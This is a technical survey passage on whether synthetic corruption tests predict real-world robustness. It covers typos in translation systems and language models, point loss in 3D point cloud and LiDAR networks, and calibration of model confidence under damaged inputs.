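These systems are now mainly of historical interest, since modern language models have trained on far more text, including a lot of misspelt text. The experiment is still useful because it used errors that people actually made, whereas most newer studies generate errors by program.

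### Training on artificial errors

Testing only on artificial typing errors can make a system seem much better at handling human errors than it is. Belinkov and Bisk trained a simple French translation system on text with neighbouring-key errors. Its BLEU score on such errors rose from 4.3 to 29.8, but its score on human errors rose only from 12.6 to 13.2. Training on human errors raised the human-error score to 27.5.

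Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, had more success with a wider mixture. They left 60% of the training words alone and gave 10% each a random deletion, insertion, replacement or swap. These are their BLEU scores on text with human misspellings:

| Source language | Words misspelt in the test | Trained on clean text | Trained with artificial errors |
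|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.6 | 18.9 |

At the highest rate of misspelling, the German score fell by 21.7 points without noise training, and the training recovered 10.9 of them, or 50%. It recovered 28% of the loss for French and 21% for Czech. The benefit was much smaller at more ordinary rates. With 2.4% of German words misspelt, noise training raised the score by 0.2 points, less than the 0.7 points by which it lowered the score on clean text.

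The gains depended on which errors were used in training. For German at the highest rate, training on deletions alone raised the score by 4.9 points, insertions by 2.5 and swaps by 1.6, while replacements alone lowered it by 0.5. Yet removing replacements from the full mixture lowered its score by 3.1 points, so they helped in combination with the others. Karpukhin and colleagues think deletions and insertions are valuable because they change the distances between letters, so the network must learn to tolerate letters in unexpected places. Uniform replacement never changes these distances, so a test with only replacements misses a kind of damage that human errors often cause.

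None of this significantly changed translation scores on Reddit posts, which went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. These posts contain fairly few misspellings. They are more often difficult because of new words, emoticons, unusual grammar and deliberate shortenings such as *catho* for *catholique*. A typo test is therefore relevant to only some of the problems in noisy user text.

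In Tao and colleagues' more recent results, the effect of noise training also varies with the share of characters replaced. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With 30% of characters replaced, noise training raised accuracy from 57% to 62%, but at 10% it lowered accuracy from 79% to 77%, and on clean reviews from 90% to 87%. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model gained accuracy at both noise levels and lost none on clean reviews. A gain under heavy random noise is therefore poor evidence of a gain at the rates people mistype.

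### Newer language models

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested how well 41 openly available models with up to 9 billion parameters sorted 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm. They then added typos to the requests by randomly replacing, inserting and deleting characters. Among the 28 models with accuracy above 30% without typos, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 25.9 points.

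Ganesh and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy does not predict robustness to typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but typos lowered it by 11.7 points to 60.1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.3 points, falling from 62.4% to 61.1%, which left the two models almost level. On these figures, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be the better choice only for text with at least as many errors as the test.

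The sizes of the drops are uncertain because the typos were drawn at random only once and the test used only 500 requests. A drop of 1.3 points could easily be 0 or 4 in another sample. The largest drop was in a model trained to reason at length before answering, and some of its extra errors may have come from reaching the test's limit of 20 output tokens. Changing the text to lower case made no difference to any of the 28 models, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case.

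**Reasoning and frontier models.** *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* covers larger commercial models as well. The figures below are average accuracies over four sets of questions, with one wrong character in 10% of the words:

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
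| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Accuracy on clean text predicts how the models rank on damaged text quite well here, because they differ so much in ability, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy each one loses. The most surprising result is that GPT-5.4 lost more under neighbouring-key errors with its reasoning mode on (14.7 points) than with it off (9.3). The commercial models were tested on only 100 questions, so part of that gap may be chance, and GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reasoning will help a model handle typos.

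The three open models did worse on swaps than on neighbouring-key errors, while the OpenAI models did the opposite. A test with only one kind of error can therefore exaggerate or hide the difference between two models. Qwen3.5-9B trails GPT-4o by 6.6 points on neighbouring-key errors and by 11.6 points on swaps.

Accuracy fell most on maths problems. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with neighbouring-key errors and to 56.9% with swaps, and damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a changed digit can change the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues leave numbers unchanged for this reason. On their multilingual maths problems, the Qwen models' average fell from about 40% to 27%, but only after 70% of the words contained errors.

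The effect of typos varies by task. In Zhao and colleagues' study, typos in 10% of the words hardly affected how well the Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another, but lowered their scores on questions about a passage by roughly 5 points. *LANTERN* (2026) finds that typos steadily lower accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, but have no clear effect on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. It explains this by arguing that the difficulty of GPQA outweighs the typos. A simpler possibility is that the small models it tested were not far above guessing on GPQA, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

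Larger models are often less affected by typos, but not always. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly without typos, and the larger models kept more of their accuracy. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, the smallest Gemma model's score fell by 9.9% and the largest's by 3.7%. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* also reports smaller losses at 70 billion parameters, though swaps still lowered GSM8K scores by 13 points. The clearest exceptions come from Korean.

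### Korean and Japanese

A Korean syllable is a block of two or more letters, called jamo, that people type one at a time. The block 감 (*gam*) has three. If the typist misses the last one, the result is 가 (*ga*), another valid syllable, so nothing looks misspelt. If the typist enters the letters in the wrong order, the result is separate jamo instead of a block. A program that replaces whole characters at random does not reliably produce either error.

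Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, applied five kinds of typing error to 35,030 exam questions, at rates up to 25% of the syllables. The largest drop in accuracy was 10.0 points. When jamo were swapped, the accuracy of EXAONE 7.8B, a Korean–English model, fell from 47.2% to an average of 41.4% across five error rates, and that of the 2.4-billion-parameter version fell from 41.9% to 38.4%. Guessing gives 25% on these questions, so the larger model lost about 26% of its advantage over guessing and the smaller one about 21%. Two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, also lost more accuracy from jamo errors than from missing spaces.

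Lee and Lee compared their error types with a record of 729,755 real Korean typing and dictation errors and found that the types covered 96.2% of them. This is one of the few direct links between a recent typo test and real mistakes. It also shows that a model's average loss depends on how common each error type is. Missing spaces occurred in 43.5% of real keyboard errors but hardly affected the models, while transposed jamo, the most harmful type for EXAONE 7.8B, occurred in only 3.9%. That model's average loss is 3.1 points if the five types count equally, but 2.3 if they are weighted by their frequency in the keyboard record.

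Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy on both clean and damaged questions, but for three of the four main models it widened the gap between clean questions and those with substituted jamo. Qwen3-4B's loss grew from 3.7 to 5.8 points, although its accuracy on the damaged questions rose from 46.8% to 47.9%. This resembles the GPT-5.4 result, except that here reasoning still left users better off. Running a Korean grammar corrector first lowered all four models' accuracy on questions with substituted jamo by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

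Most people type Japanese by entering Latin letters, which software then converts into Japanese characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of *sanka*, which becomes the word for "participation". If the typist swaps the last two letters and enters *sanak*, the software produces two unrelated characters and a stray "k", so the error changes the whole word, including the part typed correctly.

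Eleven models were tested on 384 questions. Their average accuracy was 60.9% on clean text, 54.2% after wrong keys and 56.2% after reversed ones. Replacing words with others that sound the same lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. In one question, "currently" became "original sin", and the model still answered correctly because the rest of the sentence made the meaning clear. But the program changed only questions containing a word from its list of sound-alikes, and then only in a tenth of cases. Many questions may have stayed the same, so the small average loss doesn't show that such errors are harmless when they occur.

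The wrong-key results may exaggerate the problem in practice. Typists often notice and correct nonsense, while a plausible wrong word is easier to overlook. A simulator that models only keystrokes ignores these corrections, so it includes errors that people would have fixed before the text reached a model.

### When the random test overstates or understates the harm

The most common reason for an exaggerated result is that the replacement rate is too high. Replacing 10% of characters damages far more words than most people would leave misspelt in a message. When the share of damaged words is similar, random and human errors may be closer in effect than the headline results suggest. In Karpukhin and colleagues' mildest German test, 2.4% of words had human misspellings and the BLEU score fell by about 4%. Random replacement damages the same share of five-letter words when $p$ is about 0.005,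 and Tao and colleagues' curves imply a loss of roughly 3% to 4% at that rate. The tasks and models are very different, so the agreement could be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that random characters are wildly unrealistic at low rates.

The random test is more likely to understate the harm when a mistake produces a different valid word. On an English keyboard, "v" is next to "b", so "probable" can become "provable". This change is roughly one in 30 of the possible neighbouring-key slips in the word, but only about one in 600 of the possible random replacements. The tokenizer may have a token for "provable", in which case the input contains no sign of the error. Many of the French errors that Belinkov and Bisk collected were also valid words, either one that sounds like the correct word or the wrong form of a verb.

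Random placement also spreads errors over words that hardly matter. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns doctors' questions into database searches. Typing errors in a clinical term lowered the share of exactly correct results by 5.9 points, while other rewording, such as using brand names for drugs or abbreviations for diseases, changed it by between −0.3 and +1.3 points. If a ten-word question has one such term and a program damages one word at random, it will miss the term nine times out of ten. Drug names are long and unfamiliar, so people probably misspell them more often than the words around them. A hospital that tests such a system should put typing errors in drug and disease names and report those results separately.

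## Whether random point loss predicts results with real sensors

Random dropout thins a 3D scan evenly, but real scanners lose points in patterns. A scanner in front of a chair records only the side that faces it, dirt on the sensor can blank out a whole scan line, and dark paint may reflect too little light to register. A network that stays accurate under random dropout may not stay accurate under these losses.

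### Why PointNet tolerates missing points

PointNet, the early design that stayed accurate under random deletion, processes each point separately and then combines the results. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, write its output for a point cloud $S$ as

$$f(S)=\gamma\Big(\max_{x\in S}h(x)\Big).$$

Here $h$ turns a point $x$ into $K$ numbers, called features. Taking the maximum, called max pooling, keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points in the cloud, and $\gamma$ turns those $K$ values into a label.

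Their theorem states that every cloud $S$ has a critical set $C_S$ and a larger set $N_S$ such that

$$f(T)=f(S)\quad\text{whenever}\quad C_S\subseteq T\subseteq N_S,\qquad\text{with } |C_S|\le K.$$

For each of the $K$ features, $C_S$ includes one point that attains the maximum, so it has at most $K$ points. $N_S$ contains every possible point whose features are all at or below those maxima. Deleting points outside $C_S$ or adding points from $N_S$ therefore does not change the maxima or the output computed from them.

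For a toy case, take a lamp with five points and three features:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the shade | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B, on the shade | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C, on the base | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| D, on the base | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| E, on the stem | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The maxima are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the critical set is A and C. There are ten ways to delete two of the five points. Three of them keep A and C, so the output doesn't change. Five lower one or more maxima by only 0.1, because a neighbour with a similar value becomes the new maximum. The other two remove either the whole shade or the whole base, and one feature then falls by more than half. An obstacle in front of the shade causes such a drop every time, whereas random deletion causes one in a fifth of cases.

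The limit on the size of the critical set has little practical use. PointNet has 1,024 features and usually receives 1,024 points, so every point could be critical. Plots by Qi and colleagues show critical points tracing an object's skeleton, which suggests a smaller set. But even with only 100 critical points, the chance of keeping all of them when half the cloud is dropped at random is below one in $10^{30}$.

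PointNet must therefore tolerate point loss mostly because neighbouring points replace the lost ones, as in the toy case. If each point is lost independently with probability $p$, the largest surviving value of a feature is the $r$-th largest of the original values with probability $(1-p)p^{r-1}$. Its average rank is $1/(1-p)$, which is 2 when half the points are lost and 4 when three quarters are lost. Nearby points have similar features, so the second- or fourth-largest value is often close to the largest. This argument fails when neighbouring points are lost together.

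Max pooling also explains PointNet's weakness to stray points, since a single stray point can raise many maxima at once. Training on stray points can reduce this weakness. Qi and colleagues report that networks trained this way were more than 80% accurate when 20% of the points were stray.

In a deletion test, PointNet lost 3.7 percentage points of accuracy when half the points were missing. VoxNet, which divides space into a 32×32×32 grid and records which cells contain a point, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. A cube that filled this grid would have 5,768 surface cells, more than five for each of the 1,024 points. Most occupied cells would therefore hold a single point, and deleting half the points would empty nearly half of them. Both networks use max pooling, but PointNet takes each maximum over the whole cloud while VoxNet pools only within small blocks of its grid, so a missing point has far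 fewer possible replacements in VoxNet.

### Random points and influential points

In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues tested PointNet and two later designs, PointNet++ and DGCNN, on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 categories. PointNet++ applies PointNet to small neighbourhoods and merges the results, while DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours. The researchers deleted up to 200 of each object's 1,024 points, choosing either random points or those that mattered most to the network's output.

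Deleting a point has no gradient, so they instead calculated how fast the network's loss (its training error) rises as a point slides towards the object's centre, where it says little about the shape. With $L$ for the loss and $r_i$ for the distance of point $i$ from the centre, the score is

$$s_i=-r_i^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}.$$

The program deleted the five highest-scoring points, recalculated all the scores, and repeated this until 200 points were gone.

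| Network | Accuracy, up to 200 random points deleted | Accuracy, 200 influential points deleted |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87–89% | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% |

PointNet still classified 87.7% of objects correctly after 200 random points were deleted. Its accuracy stayed above 80% with 600 random points deleted, but deleting the 600 most influential points reduced it almost to zero.

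The influential points always formed clusters, such as the base of a lamp, and random deletion almost never removes a whole cluster. Deleting the clusters chosen for PointNet also considerably lowered the accuracy of the other two networks, so their importance was not specific to PointNet.

But 44.3% is too pessimistic as a forecast for ordinary use. Real obstacles aren't positioned to cause the most errors, and the scoring method needs the correct label, which has no effect on where a real obstacle is. People also mistook several of the damaged objects for something else, so part of the drop comes from labels that no longer fit.

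The order of the networks is more worrying because it reversed between two tests. When influential points were deleted, DGCNN held up best and PointNet worst. In the heavier random deletion test by Ren and colleagues, average accuracy was 87.6% for PointNet, 84.1% for PointNet++ and 75.2% for DGCNN. The two tests delete different numbers of points, which may explain some of the reversal.

### Single points, clusters and hidden sides

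ModelNet-C, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, treats real faults as combinations of seven basic corruptions: scaling, rotation, jitter (small random shifts), and the loss or addition of points, either across the whole object or in local clusters. For example, background left in a scan adds points both across the object and in clusters. An object hidden behind another and a badly cropped scan both lose points in clusters.

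Global loss deletes up to 75% of the points at random. Local loss deletes 100 to 500 points in one to eight clusters, each made up of a randomly chosen point and its nearest neighbours. Scores are corruption errors relative to DGCNN, which scores 1, and lower is better. PointNet scores 0.500 on global loss and 1.072 on local loss. Its average over all seven corruptions is 1.422, the worst of the 14 methods tested. Stray points account for much of that average, but it would still be worse than DGCNN's if they were left out.

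Across the ten network designs in the benchmark, accuracy under global loss is weakly correlated with accuracy under local loss, with a rank correlation of about 0.25. The correlation drops to about zero without RPC, which Ren and colleagues designed using what they had learned from the other nine.

The way a network groups points explains some of the differences. PointNet++ collects neighbours within a fixed radius, so points at the edge of a hole lose many of theirs. DGCNN takes a fixed number of nearest neighbours, so at the edge of a hole it includes points from farther away. This helps with holes but probably hurts when points are thinned evenly, because with three quarters of a surface's points gone, the same number of neighbours covers a patch about twice as wide as in training.

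ModelNet40-C, from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions*, adds a more realistic kind of loss. For its occlusion test, the program traces rays from a viewpoint to the original computer model and keeps only the surfaces they hit. Its LiDAR test does the same and also imitates a scanner's line pattern. Both use five viewing angles in place of five severities. The table gives error rates for the six designs in both benchmarks:

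| Network | ModelNet-C, single points | ModelNet-C, clusters | ModelNet40-C, clusters | ModelNet40-C, occlusion | ModelNet40-C, LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 12.4% | 22.2% | 12.0% | 52.3% | 54.9% |
| PCT | 13.1% | 20.7% | 14.5% | 56.6% | 76.7% |
| PointNet++ | 15.9% | 37.3% | 10.7% | 54.7% | 66.5% |
| RSCNN | 20.0% | 31.4% | 13.8% | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| DGCNN | 24.8% | 20.7% | 15.4% | 59.2% | 81.0% |
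| SimpleView | 30.8% | 28.1% | 20.1% | 55.5% | 82.2% |

Random deletion badly understates the harm from a one-sided view. PointNet misclassifies about one object in eight after random deletion, but more than half after either ray-traced test, occlusion or LiDAR. These two corruptions have average errors of 55.0% and 71.6%, the highest of the benchmark's 15. Deleting random clusters gives an average error of 14.4%, about 7 points above the error on undamaged objects.

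A one-sided view may also put the points in the wrong position, because software usually centres an object before the network processes it. If only half of a sphere's surface is visible, the centre of the remaining points is half a radius from the sphere's true centre, so centring misplaces every point by that distance.

Single-point loss predicts how the networks rank on the LiDAR test better than it predicts the size of their errors. The rank correlation between single-point loss and the LiDAR test is 0.83, but between single-point loss and occlusion it is only 0.31. With six networks, a correlation of 0.83 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the LiDAR result is encouraging but not conclusive.

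The two cluster tests delete points in much the same way, but PointNet++ ranks worst of the six in ModelNet-C and best in ModelNet40-C. The holes may differ in size, and the two teams used separately trained networks. A good score for "local loss" on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another.

Some of the error under occlusion may be unavoidable, because a cup seen from the wrong side can look like a vase. Sun and colleagues inspected the damaged objects and judged them still recognizable, but they report no human error rate. At least part of the error is avoidable, since TENT, a method that adjusts a network to the incoming test data, reduced the average error to 47.6% for occlusion and 54.1% for LiDAR.

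Training with RSMix, which combines parts of two objects, also lowered DGCNN's average error on the benchmark's five density corruptions, from 37.4% to 28.8%. Sun and colleagues point out that RSMix's training examples resemble these corruptions, which probably explains some of the gain. Qi and colleagues had earlier reported a more favourable result, also after training on similar damage. They trained PointNet to label the parts of objects in both complete and simulated one-sided scans, and its overlap score was only 5.3% lower on the one-sided scans than on complete ones.

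### How a scanner loses points

A LiDAR scanner on a car typically sends out 32 or 64 laser beams at different heights and rotates them. Losing a beam removes a horizontal line of points from everything around the car.

If a sensor's neighbouring beams are 0.4° apart and each beam takes a reading every 0.17°, about five beams hit a pedestrian who is 1.7 metres tall, half a metre wide and 50 metres away, with about three points on each beam. If each of these 15 points disappears independently with probability one half, all of them disappear in one scan out of 32,768. If each beam fails independently with probability one half, all five fail in one scan out of 32. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the pedestrian loses every point about a thousand times as often when whole beams fail.

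Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, simulate eight kinds of fault in recorded driving scenes, at three severities each. Six of them can remove or replace points:

- **Fog** weakens distant returns the most, and replaces a return when the reflection from the fog itself is stronger.
- **Snow** fills the air with simulated flakes, which can block a beam or send back a false return.
- **Wet ground** removes points on the road whose weakened return is below the scanner's noise level.
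- **Missing beams** deletes every point on randomly chosen beams.
- **Incomplete echo** deletes a random share of the points on vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles, to imitate dark surfaces.
- **Cross-sensor** deletes some beams and thins out the rest, to imitate a different scanner.

The other two, motion blur and crosstalk (interference from another car's scanner), shift points instead.

In the fog simulation, a return from a distance $R$ keeps a share $e^{-2\alpha R}$ of its strength, where $\alpha$ describes the density of the fog and the factor of 2 accounts for the light travelling both ways. With $\alpha=0.02$ per metre, the share is 67% at 10 metres, 14% at 50 metres and 2% at 100 metres. Unlike the random deletion that Kumar and colleagues used to imitate fog, this simulation can also turn a return from a distant car into a false nearby point in empty air.

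Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, retrained a set of networks that assign a category to every point and tested them on the Robo3D faults. Incomplete echo is the fault closest to random deletion, though it affects only some categories. These are the results on nuScenes scenes, as mean intersection over union (mIoU), where higher is better:

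| Network | Incomplete echo | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| MinkowskiNet | 63.8% | 53.6% |
| SPVCNN | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| WaffleIron | 61.5% | 56.1% |
| Cylinder3D | 60.5% | 59.9% |
| FRNet | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| HARP-NeXt | 56.1% | 72.2% |
| CENet | 53.3% | 67.0% |

The networks' ranking in fog is almost the reverse of their ranking on incomplete echo, with a rank correlation of −0.86. The three networks that do worst on incomplete echo do best in fog, and all three convert the scan into a flat image of distances at some stage. On SemanticKITTI, which was recorded with a different scanner, the correlation is instead about +0.5 across nine networks. A buyer could not safely use scores on random deletion to choose a network for fog.

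### A real change of scanner

The same study also tested the networks on ParisLuco3D, a set of street scans recorded in Paris, some in rain. SemanticKITTI comes from a 64-beam scanner and ParisLuco3D from a 32-beam one, so for networks trained on SemanticKITTI, the change of scanner was a real version of the cross-sensor fault.

FRNet outscored MinkowskiNet on the simulated version, 51.1% to 46.1%, but in Paris it scored 3.4% and MinkowskiNet scored 33.3%. FRNet had also tied for the best mean corruption error over all eight faults, at 99.5 against 100.0 for MinkowskiNet, the baseline.

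Paris differs from the SemanticKITTI scenes in its streets and weather as well as its scanner, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of point loss. But when the networks were trained on nuScenes, which uses the same scanner model as the Paris data, FRNet scored 28.5% in Paris and MinkowskiNet 32.5%. The change of scanner is therefore a likely cause of FRNet's collapse, which the tests that deleted beams and points from the original scans did not predict. A real change of scanner also alters the beam angles and the field of view.

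Across all networks with both scores, the rank correlation between mean corruption error and the result in Paris is only about 0.2 for the seven trained on SemanticKITTI and 0.3 for the six trained on nuScenes. These samples are too small to rule out a stronger relationship.

Corruption benchmarks predict results with real sensors better in tests with single objects. Ren and colleagues also evaluated their models on ScanObjectNN, a collection of scanned real objects with leftover background and inaccurate cropping. Mean corruption error on ModelNet-C correlated strongly with accuracy on these scans, while clean accuracy on ModelNet40 hardly correlated at all. This supports using the average over seven corruptions as a predictor, but not random deletion alone. The two measures can rank a model very differently, since PointNet had the worst average of all the models but one of the best scores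 for random deletion.

### Recorded snow, rain and fog

Networks trained on clear-weather scans perform worse in bad weather. *Source-Only Cross-Weather LiDAR via Geometry-Aware Point Drop* (Cheong and An, 2025) reports an mIoU of 24.4% in recorded fog, rain and snow for a network trained only on SemanticKITTI, compared with 54.7% for a reference model called "Oracle".

Deleting points during training seems to help only a little, which suggests that point loss is not the main problem. PointDR, an earlier method that trains on randomly shifted and thinned scans, reached only 26.4%. Cheong and An's method learns which regions to thin, favouring edges, corners and sparse areas, and reached 39.2%. A version listed without the deletion step scored 38.3%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the training, including selective shifts in the positions of points.

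Deleting points also helps training only up to a limit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* that heavy thinning and shifting can make the points on a car look like vegetation, so the original label no longer fits. The same objection applies to a dropout test at its highest severities.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five car detectors trained on clear-weather scans. The test scans were recorded in Michigan's Upper Peninsula and contained 30,104 labelled cars. Surprisingly, all five detectors did better in heavier snow, measured by the number of points in each scan that came from falling snow. The same trend appeared, though less steadily, in a second collection from Canada.

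Falling snow did some harm, since filtering out the snowflakes raised average precision by 6.72% on average in the Michigan scans. But even after filtering, precision still rose as the snow got heavier. The cars in heavy snow had returned more points, which outweighed the harm. Yang and Bos suggest, but have not tested, that snow on a car makes it slightly larger and scatters laser light back to the scanner, whereas bare paint reflects much of it away like a mirror. The result compares heavier snow with lighter snow, so it doesn't show that detectors work better in snow than in clear weather.

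Simulations usually show the opposite trend, a steady decline as snowfall increases, because they model snow in the air but not on the cars. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticizes physics-based weather models more broadly for often relying on simplifying assumptions.

The Michigan study also offers some support for random deletion. The number of points on a car and its distance were the best predictors of whether a detector found it, while the amount of falling snow hardly mattered. Random deletion directly lowers the number of points, so it tests one of these two predictors. However, it is an inaccurate imitation of snow, because worse weather does not always mean fewer points on each car.

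Simulated weather can still be useful for training. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), detectors trained on clear scans did very poorly on the Canadian snow scans, and adding some of those scans to the training data helped greatly. Replacing the clear scans in that mixture with simulated snow helped further. However, for detectors trained on one of the two clear collections, part of the gain from real scans may come from training on a new sensor, because that collection comes from a 64-beam scanner and the Canadian scans come from a 32-beam one.

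### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies scores the same networks on both random deletion and real sensor faults with the same scenes, scanner and labels, so they can't show whether random deletion ranks networks correctly for real faults. The Paris scans come from different streets as well as a different scanner, and the snow studies don't include random deletion.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, come closer. They drove about 700 km around Beijing in winter and labelled 10,117 frames, including clear scenes, recorded snow and fog, and versions of the recorded faults simulated with Robo3D and three other tools. They describe noticeable differences between the simulated and recorded data. The simulated frames were made from the clear drives, so they don't show the same cars in the same places as the recorded snow and fog.

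A fixed scanner beside a car park would avoid that problem, because it could record the same parked cars in clear air and again in fog. The team would count how many points each car lost in the fog, then delete the same number at random from that car in the clear scan. If a network found as many cars in the thinned scan as in the fog, the number of lost points would be enough to explain the missed cars. If it found more in the thinned scan, the pattern of the loss or the false points from the fog would matter as well. Repeating this with a few dozen networks would show whether random deletion at least ranks them in the same order as fog does.

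Until someone does this, testers can make a dropout score more useful by reporting accuracy against the number of points left on each object. An engineer who knows how many points a scanner returns from a pedestrian at 50 metres in fog can then look up the accuracy for that number, although it won't account for missing beams, hidden sides or false points.

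## Whether confidence stays trustworthy when inputs are damaged

Most classifiers give a probability for every label, and the highest serves as the model's confidence in its answer. Accuracy scores ignore confidence, and people disagree about whether reliability tests should too. Some people consider a model reliable if it keeps answering correctly when its inputs are damaged. Others accept wrong answers as long as the model's confidence falls far enough for a person or a backup system to take over. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, takes the second position for models on consumer hardware, arguing that a reliable signal of uncertainty matters more there than accuracy.

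The second account suits an office that sorts scanned letters, where an unreadable page can wait for a clerk. It is much less suited to a car at motorway speed, because nobody may be able to take over in time. It also assumes that confidence falls when accuracy does, which a corruption test can check.

### Scoring confidence

A model is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. To estimate how far a model is from this, testers sort its $n$ answers into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 of them. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

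$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It compares the probability $p_{ik}$ that the model gives label $k$ for input $i$ with $y_{ik}$, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others:

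$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2.$$

Lower is better for both. This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, while Levene and Harris halve it so that the worst prediction scores 1. Brier scores from different papers may therefore be on different scales.

Suppose three models check the same 100 noisy photographs of machine parts for cracks, and each is correct on 70. Model A is 90% confident every time. Model B is 90% confident on 50 photographs, getting 45 of them right, and 50% confident on the other 50, getting 25 right. Model C is 70% confident every time. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

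| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 70% | 0 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| C | 70% | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

If inspectors recheck every photograph on which the model is less than 80% confident, they recheck 50 photographs with B and miss 5 mistakes among the rest. With A, they recheck none and miss 30 mistakes. With C, they recheck all 100, so the model saves no work even though its ECE is perfect. The Brier score reflects both qualities in this example. C's score is 0.08 better than A's because C's average confidence is right, and B's is another 0.08 better because B's confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

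### The 2019 comparison

Corruption tests of confidence largely go back to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), who knew of no earlier large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They tested networks on 80 damaged versions each of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using 16 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption types at five severities. They also used rotated and shifted handwritten digits, newsgroup posts on topics absent from training, and advertising records with some entries randomly replaced. The newsgroup posts had no added typing errors, so that test does not show how damaged characters affect confidence.

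Temperature scaling, one of the methods compared, divides a network's raw scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. The developer chooses $T$ using undamaged held-out data. With two labels and a raw score gap of 4, an unadjusted network is 98% confident, and $T=2$ lowers this to 88% without changing the most likely label. If noise makes the network wrong more often but leaves the gap at 4, its confidence stays at 88%, because $T$ does not change with the noise.

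The other main methods average several predictions. An ensemble averages separately trained networks, ten in this study, and dropout averages repeated runs of one network with random units switched off. If damage makes the predictions disagree, the average becomes less confident. These are the ECE values over all the damaged versions:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
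|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Good calibration on clean data did not ensure good calibration on damaged data. With every method tested, accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity rose. Temperature scaling had a low expected calibration error under mild damage, but the error rose sharply under heavier damage. On the advertising records, temperature scaling did slightly worse than no adjustment, with a median Brier score of 0.391 compared with 0.385.

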